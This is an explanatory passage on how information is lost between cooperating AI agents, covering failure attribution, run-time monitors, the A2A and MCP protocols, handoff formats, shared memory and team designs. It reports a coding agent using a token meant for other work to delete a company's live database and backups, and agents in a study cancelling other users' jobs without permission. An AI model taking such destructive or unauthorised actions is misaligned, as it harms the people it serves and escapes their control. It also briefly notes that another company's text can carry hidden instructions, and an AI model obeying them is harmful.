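An investigator can sometimes test an explanation of a failure directly. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that investigates failed programming runs by executing code, running tests and reading error logs. Its best version agreed with people about the type of cause almost as closely as people agreed with one another (kappa 0.833 compared with 0.929). Weaker models tended to attribute failures to the task and give plausible defences of the agent. Identifying the type of cause is easier than finding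 the exact step where the failure began, and software often comes with tests that other work lacks.

### Catching the error during the run

Finding the error while the agents are still working would let a builder stop the damage, but a monitor has only the steps taken so far. Zhang and colleagues note that an error may not be recognisable at that point. If the monitor waits for more evidence, other agents may build on the mistake in the meantime.

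*AgentForesight* (2026) treats this as a choice, after every step, between letting the run continue and raising an alarm. In one example, a search agent returned the town of Horwich instead of the correct answer, Bolton, and the manager carried the mistake through to the end. Gemini 3 Flash raised an alarm at step 2, before the error occurred at step 3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified the whole run as safe. A small model trained for this task attributed the error to the search agent, at step 5.

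Pitre and colleagues trained monitors to predict whether a problem such as premature consensus will appear in the next round of a debate between agents. The monitors use data about the agents' answers, including how much the agents disagree, how often they change their minds and how confident they are, but not the text of their messages. They catch a very high share of these problems before the final answer.

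A monitor for premature consensus would raise false alarms. Pitre and colleagues found premature consensus in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, so even a monitor that detected it perfectly would interrupt a fifth of the debates that were going to end well. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers another check of the evidence, but it would waste a lot of time if each alarm stopped the work until a person responded.

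### What the human overseer sees

The person overseeing the system also has a partial view, usually much narrower than that of the models in these experiments. The overseer typically receives only the lead agent's report, which summarizes the subagents' own summaries. In the Leeds example, that report could truthfully state that the program runs, the tests pass and the reviewer has approved it.

An overseer may also have information that the agents lack. If only two directors know that the chain has sold the Leeds branch, either of them is better placed than any agent to catch the error. But a director who is told only that "the export works" has no reason to object. With a count of exported customers by branch, a director would probably have spotted the mistake in seconds.

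In TeamBench, Kim and colleagues ran 40 sessions with human participants under the same separation of roles used for agents. People working alone worked through the task directly. Teams of people put more effort into coordinating the information each member lacked. People paired with agents often slipped into approving work quickly. Forty sessions across three arrangements is a small sample, and an experiment may give people less reason to check carefully than a real mailing to thousands of customers. Still, the result suggests that having a person approve the work doesn't guarantee that anyone examines it.

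Giving the overseer the full trace doesn't solve this by itself. In Luo and colleagues' tests, reading a LongRCA Bench trace in one go took about 52,000 tokens on average. That is perhaps 40,000 words, which would take a person well over two hours to read, and few overseers will spend that long on a report that looks fine. Models can read traces cheaply. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method cost about $1.90 for 1,228 mostly short runs. But on LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues' method came within five steps of the error only 37.4% of the time, so a person who read only the steps around the model's guess would usually miss the error.

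A narrower check, for a single requirement, is often more practical. If one company holds all the logs, an overseer can take a requirement from the specification and search for it in the brief, the code and the tests. For the Leeds rule, this would take a minute or two and show that the lead agent never passed it on. But the overseer would have to choose that requirement, or have software check all forty pages the same way.

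## What changes when the agents belong to different companies?

When companies connect their agents, an overseer usually can't search all the logs for a missing requirement, because each company keeps its own and can refuse to show them to the others.

### One request, three companies

Suppose the chain of shops wants to post a £10 paper voucher to every customer. Its agent gives the job to the mailing firm's agent, which checks each address with a tool run by a third company. The tool recognises all the addresses, the vouchers go out, and the chain's agent is told that the task is complete. But the third company last updated its record of house moves five months ago, so several hundred vouchers reach strangers, who can spend them.

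| | Chain of shops | Mailing firm | Address company |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| What it can log | Its own agent's trace, including messages to and from the mailing firm | The chain's request, its own agent's trace, and the tool's answers | Each address it receives and the answer it returns |
| What the others tell it | The job is complete, with a count of letters sent | The customer list, the letter and the deadline | One address at a time |
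| What it may be unable to disclose | Its sales figures and the terms of the Leeds sale | Other clients' lists and prices | Other clients' lookups and its data suppliers' terms |
| The fact that only it has | Anyone can spend the vouchers | | The record of house moves is old |

The chain would probably have waited for newer data if it had known how old the record was, and the address company might have mentioned the record's age if it had known what was in the envelopes. The mailing firm's agent dealt with both companies but had no information about the record's age or the envelopes' contents.

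### What Agent2Agent passes on

The chain's agent could send its request through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for delegating work between agents, which Google launched in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the first stable version to March 2026 and reports that more than 150 organizations support the protocol. That figure doesn't measure how much work crosses company boundaries.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines the Agent Card, a file that describes an agent and is kept at a fixed web address. The card lists the agent's name, description, version, web addresses, login requirements and skills. Each company writes its own card. The card has no field for the model behind the agent, the age of its data or the other companies it relies on.

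The client sends a message containing text, files or structured data. The remote agent either answers directly or opens a task, which has an identifier and a status such as "working", "completed" or "input required". The task can also include its outputs, called artifacts, and a history of messages.

The remote agent's memory, plans and tools stay private unless its owner chooses to share them, a principle the specification calls "opaque execution". A vendor may attach its agent's whole trace as an artifact, but the specification doesn't require this. As Ghumare notes, A2A also doesn't describe what the remote agent calls to do the work, so the chain might never learn that the address company was involved.

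Some of what the remote agent sends can also be lost. A client that loses its connection may miss status messages, and the remote agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history. The specification therefore tells developers not to rely on messages for critical information, and to return results as artifacts. If the mailing firm's agent had learned about the old record and mentioned it only in a status message, the chain's agent might not have received the warning.

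### What the Model Context Protocol passes on

The mailing firm's agent would probably reach the address tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. In MCP, the *host* is the application that runs the agent, and a *server* is a program that offers tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the principle that the full conversation stays with the host. A server should receive only the context it needs, and it should not be able to see into other servers. A request to the address tool might look like this:

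```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "check_address",
   "arguments": {"address": "14 Mill Lane, Bradford"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "mailing-agent", "version": "1.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
     "traceparent":
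       "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"}}}
```

The address company learns the address and the name of the software that sent it, but not that the letter will contain a voucher. In the July release of Model Context Protocol (2026), each request is also independent of the others. A server that needs to connect several calls has to issue an identifier, which the agent sends back with each later call.

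The host has to maintain this separation itself. The previous version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) states that the protocol can't enforce its own security principles, so a badly designed host could put much of the conversation into a tool's arguments.

An MCP server can reply that it needs more input, and an A2A task can pause for the same reason. So the address tool could ask how recent its data must be, and the mailing firm's agent could pass the question to the chain. But the tool's developers would have to foresee that the answer mattered, and the mailing firm's agent would have to forward the question rather than guess.

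### Why companies keep the rest back

A company's prompts, tools and choice of suppliers may be much of what it sells. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents opacity as a way to protect this intellectual property and keep data private. IBM sells agent software and so has an interest in the argument, but the privacy concern is real, since a full trace from the mailing firm's agent might include details of another client's customers. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* advises companies to leave out sensitive information that an exchange doesn't need.

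Sharing more can also create security risks. If agents pass a password down a chain, every agent in the chain can read it, so Ghumare recommends sending credentials through a separate channel. Text from another company, including an Agent Card, can contain hidden instructions that the receiving model might follow.

Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. For example, under A2A's specification, servers should return the same error whether a task doesn't exist or the client isn't allowed to see it. This stops an attacker from discovering other clients' tasks, but an honest client then can't tell a lost task from one it lacks permission to see. After the voucher mailing, the chain could see that letters had gone astray, but its own log wouldn't show whether the fault lay in its list, the mailing firm's work or the address data. Even with every log in one place, models often can't find the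 step where a failure began.

### Tracing a request across companies

Engineers already follow requests through large computer systems by attaching an identifier to each one. The `traceparent` value in the example contains one number for the whole request and another for the step that made this call. Each system can record the first number and pass it on. Model Context Protocol (2026) standardised where MCP requests carry this value, and A2A's documentation recommends sending it in web headers.

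Inside one company, a trace can give a complete picture of a tool call. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) describes a trace that follows a call from the host to the server and on to whatever the server calls, and that can be viewed as one tree. But this requires every system to send its records to the same place. Between companies, the shared trace identifier helps each company find the right entry in its own log, but the company still decides what to reveal. That entry might show only that a lookup returned "valid", without the age of the data.

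Ghumare reports that builders complain about having to instrument A2A and MCP separately. Companies can add tracing to A2A through extensions, but these may be limited. For example, Aion's extension is optional and sends no tracing data back with responses.

Tracing data can also include "baggage", extra information that travels with a request. In this chain, it could carry a note that the letters contain vouchers. But every company that received the baggage could read it, and an agent would see the note only if its harness added it to the context.

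A2A also lets companies sign their Agent Cards so that clients can detect altered cards. Ghumare points out that the client must still decide whether to trust the company that signed, and that there is no standard registry of agents. Better identification would not have helped with the vouchers, because the right companies did the work.

### Contracts and legal duties

Some laws already require companies that work together to share information. The voucher mailing uses customers' names and addresses, so it would fall under the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law. The chain would normally be the "controller", which decides what the data is for, and the mailing firm would be its "processor". Article 28 requires a contract between them and requires the mailing firm to get the chain's written authorisation before bringing in another processor, so the chain should at least find out about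 the address company.

Under Article 33, a processor must tell the controller about a personal data breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it. This duty helps little when the processor's partial view keeps it from noticing the problem. Even if the misdirected letters counted as a breach, the mailing firm wouldn't have to report them until it knew they were misdirected.

The European Union has stricter rules for some industries and systems. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms' contracts to oblige technology suppliers to help when an incident affects the service. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls for written agreements in which suppliers of tools and components specify the information and technical access they will provide. Since August 2025,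 the AI Act has also required companies that supply general-purpose models to document them for developers who build on them, but these documents describe the model, not what an agent did in a particular run.

None of these provisions mentions agents' traces, so a company that wants access to a supplier's traces after a failure would be wise to include that access in the contract. A contract can also address the missing fact directly. If the chain had required address data less than a month old, the mailing firm would have had a reason to check, and no company would have had to share its traces.

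### One agent per user or one for everyone

Agents from different companies have different information, but they also serve different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied such agents in four simulated settings where users compete for a shared resource:

- Researchers share a computing budget that can't cover all their jobs.
- Programmers share a queue for testing and merging their changes before a deadline.
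- Urgent patients need same-day appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Friends or colleagues share a group order or booking.

In each setting, the researchers compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five models. These are the scores for two Claude models when the team's agents could communicate. The clinic score is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The other scores are the value the agents achieved as a share of the best possible result.

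| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, coordinators fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did.

A coordinator has everyone's information, and it also has no single user to favour. The overall results therefore can't separate the effect of divided information from that of divided interests. The clinic provides a better test because the researchers varied how the information arrived. In half the scenarios, each urgent patient's facts came in one call. In the other half, they came in two to five calls, sometimes from relatives, so different agents in a team could receive them. The patients' interests conflicted in both cases. The table gives the coordinator's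 lead over the team in percentage points:

| Coordinator's lead | Facts in one call | Facts spread over several calls |
| :- | -: | -: |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.3 | 25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 14.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.6 | 8.4 |

For the GPT models and Sonnet 5, most of the gap appeared only when the facts were spread out, so divided information was probably the main cause. Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max had similar gaps whether or not the facts were spread out. In 57% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed a patient whose facts were spread out, the agent handling the case had all the facts by its last action. It often booked a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment.

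Telling the agents to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call raised Opus 5's team score to 95% and Sonnet 5's to 92%. The patients were still competing for appointments on the same calendar, so conflicting interests did not prevent the teams from doing well.

Information also got lost in the group orders, even when agents sent it. In one type of scenario, a user asks for only a side dish and the group shares a spending limit. Across the four models tested, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed runs. But the request was in that agent's context at checkout in only 47% to 67% of completed runs, because an agent could check out before its new messages reached it. Orders honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in context, and 19% to 36% when it wasn't.

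Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this software, 73% of Opus 5's failed cases succeeded, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. Unread messages therefore caused many of the failures, but not all. In roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of team runs, at least one agent made a change that went against the user's request. Competing interests could explain some of these changes.

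Interests conflict most directly over the computing budget, but open conflict doesn't seem to explain the low scores there. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, and runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Many agents did nothing, which was a bigger problem. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent told to rank the jobs by value put Claude teams of four and eight ahead of their coordinators.

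For the merge queue, the researchers gave every agent the same priority order and had a lead drop the lowest-priority change. Both Claude models then reached 97%. A priority order supplies missing information and settles whose work comes first, so this result doesn't show which mattered more.

The results point more to scattered information and a lack of responsibility than to conflict between users. A cleaner test would show every agent all the users' requests while keeping each agent loyal to one user. The study doesn't measure the effect of company boundaries, because its agents had no trade secrets to protect and every team used a single model.

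### The deletion at PocketOS

There is little evidence from real failures between different companies' agents. MAST leaves out closed systems, and when a failure spans several companies, each company's log can look normal. One documented case involves knowledge split between two companies, but only one of them was using an agent.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was stored with the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS's founder described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane).

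The agent used an access token that PocketOS had created to manage web domains. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway did not limit what such tokens could do, so this one could also delete data, and Railway's system required no confirmation. The backups were lost too, because Railway kept them in the same storage volume. In a statement quoted in gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), Crane said that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known the token could delete data. Railway was in a position to know what the token could do, while PocketOS knew that its customers depended on the data.

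This account comes largely from the founder, who had reason to stress Railway's part in the loss. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so some of the missing knowledge was public. The agent had also used a token meant for something else, which was a mistake regardless of what either company knew.

Railway later restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported. A customer who notices a mistaken deletion during the delay can stop it, even if Railway cannot know that the data matters.

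## Do shared memory, blackboards and structured handoffs prevent the loss?

When one company runs all the agents, it can let them share more. Builders have used a fixed format for handoffs, added shared stores, and passed entire traces or even a model's internal state between agents. These designs recover some of the lost information, but an agent still has to recognise that a fact matters, and sharing more can spread false, outdated or private information.

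### Handoffs with fixed fields

A structured handoff works like a form. The sender fills in the same fields every time, usually for the goal, constraints, evidence, assumptions and open questions. In the Leeds example, the lead agent could have sent the coder this:

| Field | Entry |
| :- | :- |
| Goal | A program that exports the customer list for the mailing firm |
| Constraints | Leave out every customer of the Leeds branch, wherever they live (specification, page 31) |
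| Evidence | The full specification; the `branch` column in the database |
| Assumptions | A blank in the consent column means no |
| Open questions | Do we leave out customers who use both Leeds and another branch? |

A field for constraints gives the lead a reason to look for them, and the page number lets the coder check the wording. A field for assumptions could have exposed the voucher mistake if agent A had written "amounts are in pence" in it. But the lead could also enter the file format and column names under "Constraints", overlook page 31, and send a form that looks complete. The form would also leave out the sale if nobody but the directors knew about it.

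Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, compared structured notes with other kinds of handoff. In 739 invented tasks, a model took over a conversation, a series of tool calls or a coding job partway through. It had to respect earlier decisions and avoid repeating finished work. GPT-5.4 did best of the six models:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks on which it met every requirement |
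| :- | -: |
| A prose summary | 42.8% |
| The latest part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured notes | 52.1% |
| The full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied by the researchers | 85.3% |

The researchers held the first three to the same length. Structured notes beat the latest part of the transcript for all six models, but when the scoring also checked whether the model had recorded an order's status correctly, the notes did worse for five of the six. Most of those differences could be due to chance. Prose summaries were also competitive with structured notes in several conditions in *Handoff Debt*.

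Even a clear entry doesn't guarantee that the receiver will act on it. Li and colleagues examined 114 cases in which the notes recorded that an earlier agent had already changed a delivery address. In two of them, the new agent changed it again.

Fixed fields may help most with restrictions, which summaries tend to drop. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which a conversation contains a sensitive fact and a restriction on its use, such as an appointment with an immigration lawyer that an agent must not mention to a meeting coordinator. When three models had to condense these conversations into 25 words, they dropped 25% to 39% of the restrictions entirely, but none of the facts that the next agent needed for its task.

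The researchers then added a field listing who could see each fact. With correct entries, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B each disclosed protected information in none of 48 outputs. With 5% of the entries wrong, GPT-5-mini disclosed it in two outputs and DeepSeek-R1-32B in three. With 30% wrong, the counts rose to 11 and 15, and with the entries reversed, to 44 and 38. The correct entries came from the researchers' answer key, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would fill in the field accurately.

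### MetaGPT's documents and message pool

MetaGPT (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), an early system that relied on fixed documents, is modelled on a software company. A product manager agent writes a requirements document. An architect turns it into a list of files, data structures and interfaces, a project manager assigns the work, engineers write the code, and a quality engineer tests it.

The agents publish these documents in a shared message pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs and starts work once it has all of them. An engineer can therefore read the original requirements instead of relying on the project manager's account of them, so less information is lost along the way. Subscriptions reduce the number of irrelevant messages each agent receives, but they can also filter out important ones. For example, if the architect doesn't subscribe to the tester's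 reports, the architect could miss a problem they should know about.

With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% and 87.7% of the problems in two sets of short programming exercises, which were record scores in 2023. Such exercises are too short to test whether a detail deep in a long specification reaches the engineer agent. Part of the gain also came from letting that agent run, test and repair its program, which added 5.4 percentage points on one set. Early versions had missed errors in review.

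Hong and colleagues write that MetaGPT's documents "contain all necessary information". That was optimistic, since Cemri and colleagues later catalogued failures in seven frameworks, including MetaGPT.

### Blackboards

The blackboard design dates from the 1970s, when Carnegie Mellon University developed it for Hearsay-II, a speech recognition system. Separate programs handled sounds, words and grammar, and none could recognise a sentence alone. They wrote their hypotheses in a shared data structure, the blackboard, and each program checked it for entries it could build on. For instance, a likely word could lead the grammar program to predict the next one. When several programs were ready to run, a scheduler chose which ran first.

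A program can post a guess on a blackboard without identifying which programs will use it. This helps with private facts, because the agent that holds one often can't identify which other agents need it.

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, built a blackboard system with language models. A control agent reads the board and chooses which agents act next. Each chosen agent reads the whole board and adds a message. The agents include experts on the question, a planner, a critic that points out errors, an agent that finds contradictions, a "cleaner" that deletes useless messages, and a "decider" that ends the discussion when the board contains enough for an answer. The discussion lasts at most four rounds.

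The blackboard system averaged 81.7% on six sets of questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. The best competing team averaged 80.6%, and a single Qwen model reasoning step by step averaged 80.1%. On one of the mathematics sets, the single model outscored the blackboard system, 76.4% to 72.8%.

These modest gains are weak evidence about information loss, because every agent had the whole question. *PACE* uses the data-processing inequality to prove that messages can't add information in that situation. Discussion can still help a model that reasons imperfectly, but letting one agent think for longer can also help.

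*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) is a better test because it divides the evidence among subagents, each covering one part of a large collection of files. The main agent posts a request for the data it needs, without being told which subagent has it. On three sets of data-science problems, this design did 13% to 57% better, in relative terms, than the best of the alternatives, which included an ordinary lead agent with subagents. The main agent still has to identify what to ask for, so a coder that had no information about the Leeds sale would not post a request about it.

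Timing is another problem, because an agent may finish before a relevant entry appears. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes a board on which an agent can stop and wait until a matching post wakes it. Each post has a few exact fields and a free-text body. Ordinary software uses only the fields for matching, and only the models read the body, so a fact that appears only in the body won't wake a waiting agent.

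Deleting entries can also lose information that matters later. In the evacuation task, the height of the river looked unimportant until another agent mentioned the dam. A cleaner that read the river message before the dam message arrived might well have deleted it.

### Long-term memory with access rules

A blackboard usually serves one task, while a shared memory can last for months and serve many people. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), most frameworks either share everything, which leaks private information, or give each agent a separate store, which stops knowledge from spreading. Access rules are a compromise between the two. For example, *Mesh Memory Protocol* (2026) describes Collaborative Memory, a system that controls who can add entries, records where each one came from, and filters what each reader sees.

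*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) also limits what the memory contains. The shared workspace keeps settings, code and past versions but no conversations or reasoning. Owners control the workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can read it and connect their own data. Leaving out conversations and reasoning keeps the workspace short and protects what people said in private, but a colleague who opens it can't find out why someone rejected an earlier approach.

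Access rules can also bring back the partial view that shared memory was meant to remove. If the chain of shops marks everything about the Leeds sale as confidential, the coder won't see the one fact it needs. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* suggests letting a project manager agent read summaries of a developer's work without the code. The lead agent in the Leeds example also saw only summaries, and it missed the error.

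Permission and deletion rules for shared memory do not yet work reliably. *GateMem* (2026) tests whether a memory shared by several people is useful, enforces their permissions and deletes what they ask it to. Designs that do well on ordinary recall tests were brittle under these conditions.

A false or outdated entry in a shared store is harder to contain than a wrong message, because it can mislead every agent that reads it, and those agents may then write new entries based on it. If an agent recorded in March that a chain had a branch in Leeds, and the chain sold the branch in April, the entry would keep misleading agents until someone corrected it. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, call keeping multi-agent memory consistent the most pressing open challenge. Permissions don't prevent these errors, because an authorised agent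 can be wrong. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore proposes rules for who can make an entry permanent and what evidence they need, with a person or a formal process to settle disputes. The paper presents this as a hypothesis about good design and illustrates it with one running system.

Finally, the agents have to read the store. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents with related tasks shared a workspace, but nobody told them that other agents existed. One model's agents coordinated in 50 of 50 trials when their instructions included a reminder to check the workspace again before submitting, and in 1 of 50 without it. Agents that know about each other would probably check more often, but in Silo-Bench, where they did know, shared files were still no better than messages for most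 models.

### Passing on the full trace

Cognition's original advice was to share the whole trace, which removes the need to guess what the next agent will need. Li and colleagues' results partly support this. All six models met every requirement more often with the full history than with structured notes, by between 2 and 11 percentage points. But GPT-5.4 failed 42% of the tasks with the full history, and only 15% when the researchers gave it the current state directly. The history contained the necessary facts, but the model had to work out which still applied.

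A full trace is also long, so context rot can cancel some of the benefit, and the model that reads it sees everything in it, including protected information. Wang and colleagues let models read an original conversation that included limits on what could be disclosed. GPT-5-mini still revealed protected information in 20 of 48 outputs, and DeepSeek-R1-32B did so in 11. A stronger model did so in only one, so this problem may shrink as models improve.

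### Exchanging internal states

Some researchers have agents pass on a model's internal state instead of text. As a model reads, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. It stores them in a *KV cache* to avoid computing them again. An agent that receives a text message builds its own cache by reading it. *Beyond tokens* (2026) explains that in a *latent* handoff, the sender passes on its cache, and the receiver continues as if it had read the sender's context itself.

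If the lead agent had passed its cache to the coder, the coder would have received page 31, but sending all forty pages as text would have done the same. When both agents use the same model, the receiver could compute the same cache from the sender's full text, so most of the extra information comes from not summarizing. The main advantage of passing the cache over sending the full text is speed. The receiver also ends up with a context as long as the sender's, including any private information in it.

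The simplest form of cache sharing works only between copies of the same model, as in *Agent Primitives* (2026). For different models, *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains an additional network to translate one model's cache for another. This was about 3% to 5% more accurate than exchanging text and 2.5 times as fast. However, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu point out in *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) that both models have to read the same text, so the method is unsuitable for agents with partial views. Their alternative sends a compressed summary of what the receiver lacks. In early experiments where the models had different contexts, it produced 23% more exactly correct answers than text did and was 8.5 times as fast. The summary can presumably still leave things out.

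The biggest drawback is that people can't read a cache. An overseer can search a written brief for the word "Leeds" and see that the rule is missing, but a log of latent handoffs contains only numbers. Failure attribution is already unreliable with text and would become much harder. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) mentions hybrid designs that also send some text to make the exchange easier to control. That text would help an investigator only if it matched what the cache conveyed.

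### How team structure affects errors

Who communicates with whom also matters. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind, agents worked in isolation and software joined their outputs without comparing them. The others had a lead with subagents, peers who debated, or a lead whose subagents could also talk to one another. Every design had the same tools and the same overall computing budget. These are average success rates on five of the six benchmarks:

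| | Single agent | Lead and subagents | Peer debate |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The financial questions divide naturally, since one agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. In Minecraft, a single agent can make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team of agents assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, even though every agent could already see the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages.

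A lead can also help a team keep track of facts. Kim and colleagues measured the rate of "context omissions", where an agent fails to use something established earlier. It was 8.3% with a lead, 11.2% with peer debate and 24.1% for isolated agents, while single agents ranged from 15.8% to 25.2%. But when subagents under a lead also talked to each other, coordination failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments rose from 1.8% to 12.4%.

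The same study reports that isolated agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a lead 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. The share of tasks that failed differed much less, averaging 53.4% for single agents, 63.0% for isolated agents and 53.7% for teams with a lead across all the benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, but this threshold is a rough guide at best. Peer debate helped with the office tasks, where the single agent was already well above 45%. On the sixth benchmark, which tests command-line work, adding a lead agent worsened results even though the single agent scored only 34.4%. The statistical support for the threshold also weakens once the analysis accounts for the small number of benchmarks,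 which is only six.

### One agent against several at equal cost

Many studies give the team far more computation than the single agent. *GVS5H* (2026), for example, presents a coding system with a shared workspace and states that it does not attempt a comparison at equal token counts. A fairer test lets the single agent answer several times and takes the most common answer.

*PACE* re-examined nine studies in this way. A team had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared or reversed when the single agent could answer repeatedly. In one of the studies, for example, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated reached 71.5%. A vote on the five agents' first answers, before any of them had read the others', reached 74.7%, so the debate lowered accuracy while using more compute.

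Those agents mostly had the same evidence, so they had nothing to pool. When *PACE* divided the evidence in an experiment with an open-weight model, the debating team scored below chance, much as groups in HiddenBench did. Dividing the evidence makes discussion necessary, but the agents still have to share the relevant parts.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five team designs at limits of 100 to 10,000 reasoning tokens. The single agent was the best, or statistically tied with the best, at every limit except the smallest, which was too low for useful reasoning. The gap narrowed as the limits rose. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6% and debate 42.0%.

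The traces suggest why each design does better on some questions. On questions that only the pipeline answered correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash's pipeline had considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. On the 124 questions that only the single agent answered correctly, the pipeline had often drifted away from what was asked, and in 23 cases it had found the right answer and then lost it before the end. The two designs didn't do exactly equal amounts of reasoning, because the models didn't always use their full allowance and the single agent typically used less of it.

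### When not to divide the work

If one agent can hold all the information a task requires and use it well, dividing the task usually adds handoffs without adding information. This is especially true when each step depends on the one before, as in the Minecraft tasks, or when the parts must agree on many small decisions, as in a program. A team of agents that just discuss the same material is worth using only if it beats a vote among answers the agents produce separately.

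Dividing the work makes more sense when there is too much material for one context, or when the parts are independent, as in the financial research. It can also work for closely connected parts if software can check how they fit together. *WybeCoder* (2026) writes programs along with proofs that they are correct, and its agents work on separate subgoals while sharing their progress. With GPT-5, giving more model calls to one such team was better than starting a second, independent team until the budget reached about 1,200 calls. For a sequential agent, the equivalent point came at about 22 calls. Sometimes the work has to be divided because no single agent is allowed to see all the data. In that case, having the agents exchange facts before they settle on an answer is a better safeguard than giving them a shared folder they might not open.

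Forty pages are perhaps 30,000 tokens, well within the 200,000 that some models accept. One agent could have read the chain's whole specification and written the export program itself. It might still have overlooked page 31, so it would have been worth adding a reviewer with the same forty pages.

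## What has been seen in systems in actual use?

Since 2025, several companies have described teams of agents they built for jobs too large for one agent. Many of these teams were larger and worked for longer than those in experiments. But the accounts come from the builders, who mostly describe problems they had already solved.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes the feature that lets Claude research a question across many sources. At first, the lead agent gave its subagents short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then studied the car industry's chip shortage of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

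Anthropic rewrote the lead agent's instructions so that every brief states an objective, an output format, which tools and sources to use, and where the task ends. Course slides from UT Austin give an example of a vague brief, which asks a subagent to be thorough and report what matters. Their bounded version asks for at most five claims from official sources, each with a web address and the exact supporting passage, and tells the subagent to stop after three sources.

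Anthropic also let subagents save their work to files and send the lead only a reference, so that an agent that needed the details could read the original instead of the lead's retelling. The lead saved its plan outside its context too, in case the harness truncated the conversation. When Anthropic published the post, the lead still waited for each group of subagents to finish, so it couldn't redirect one that had started in the wrong direction.

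In Anthropic's internal tests, the multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, according to ZenML. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from extra computation. The comparison covers the whole design, so it doesn't show how much the better briefs or the files helped.

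### Long-running teams of coding agents

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described its experiments with large teams of agents in a post called "Scaling long-running autonomous coding". The agents first worked as equals. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, locked the file, claimed a task and released the lock. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

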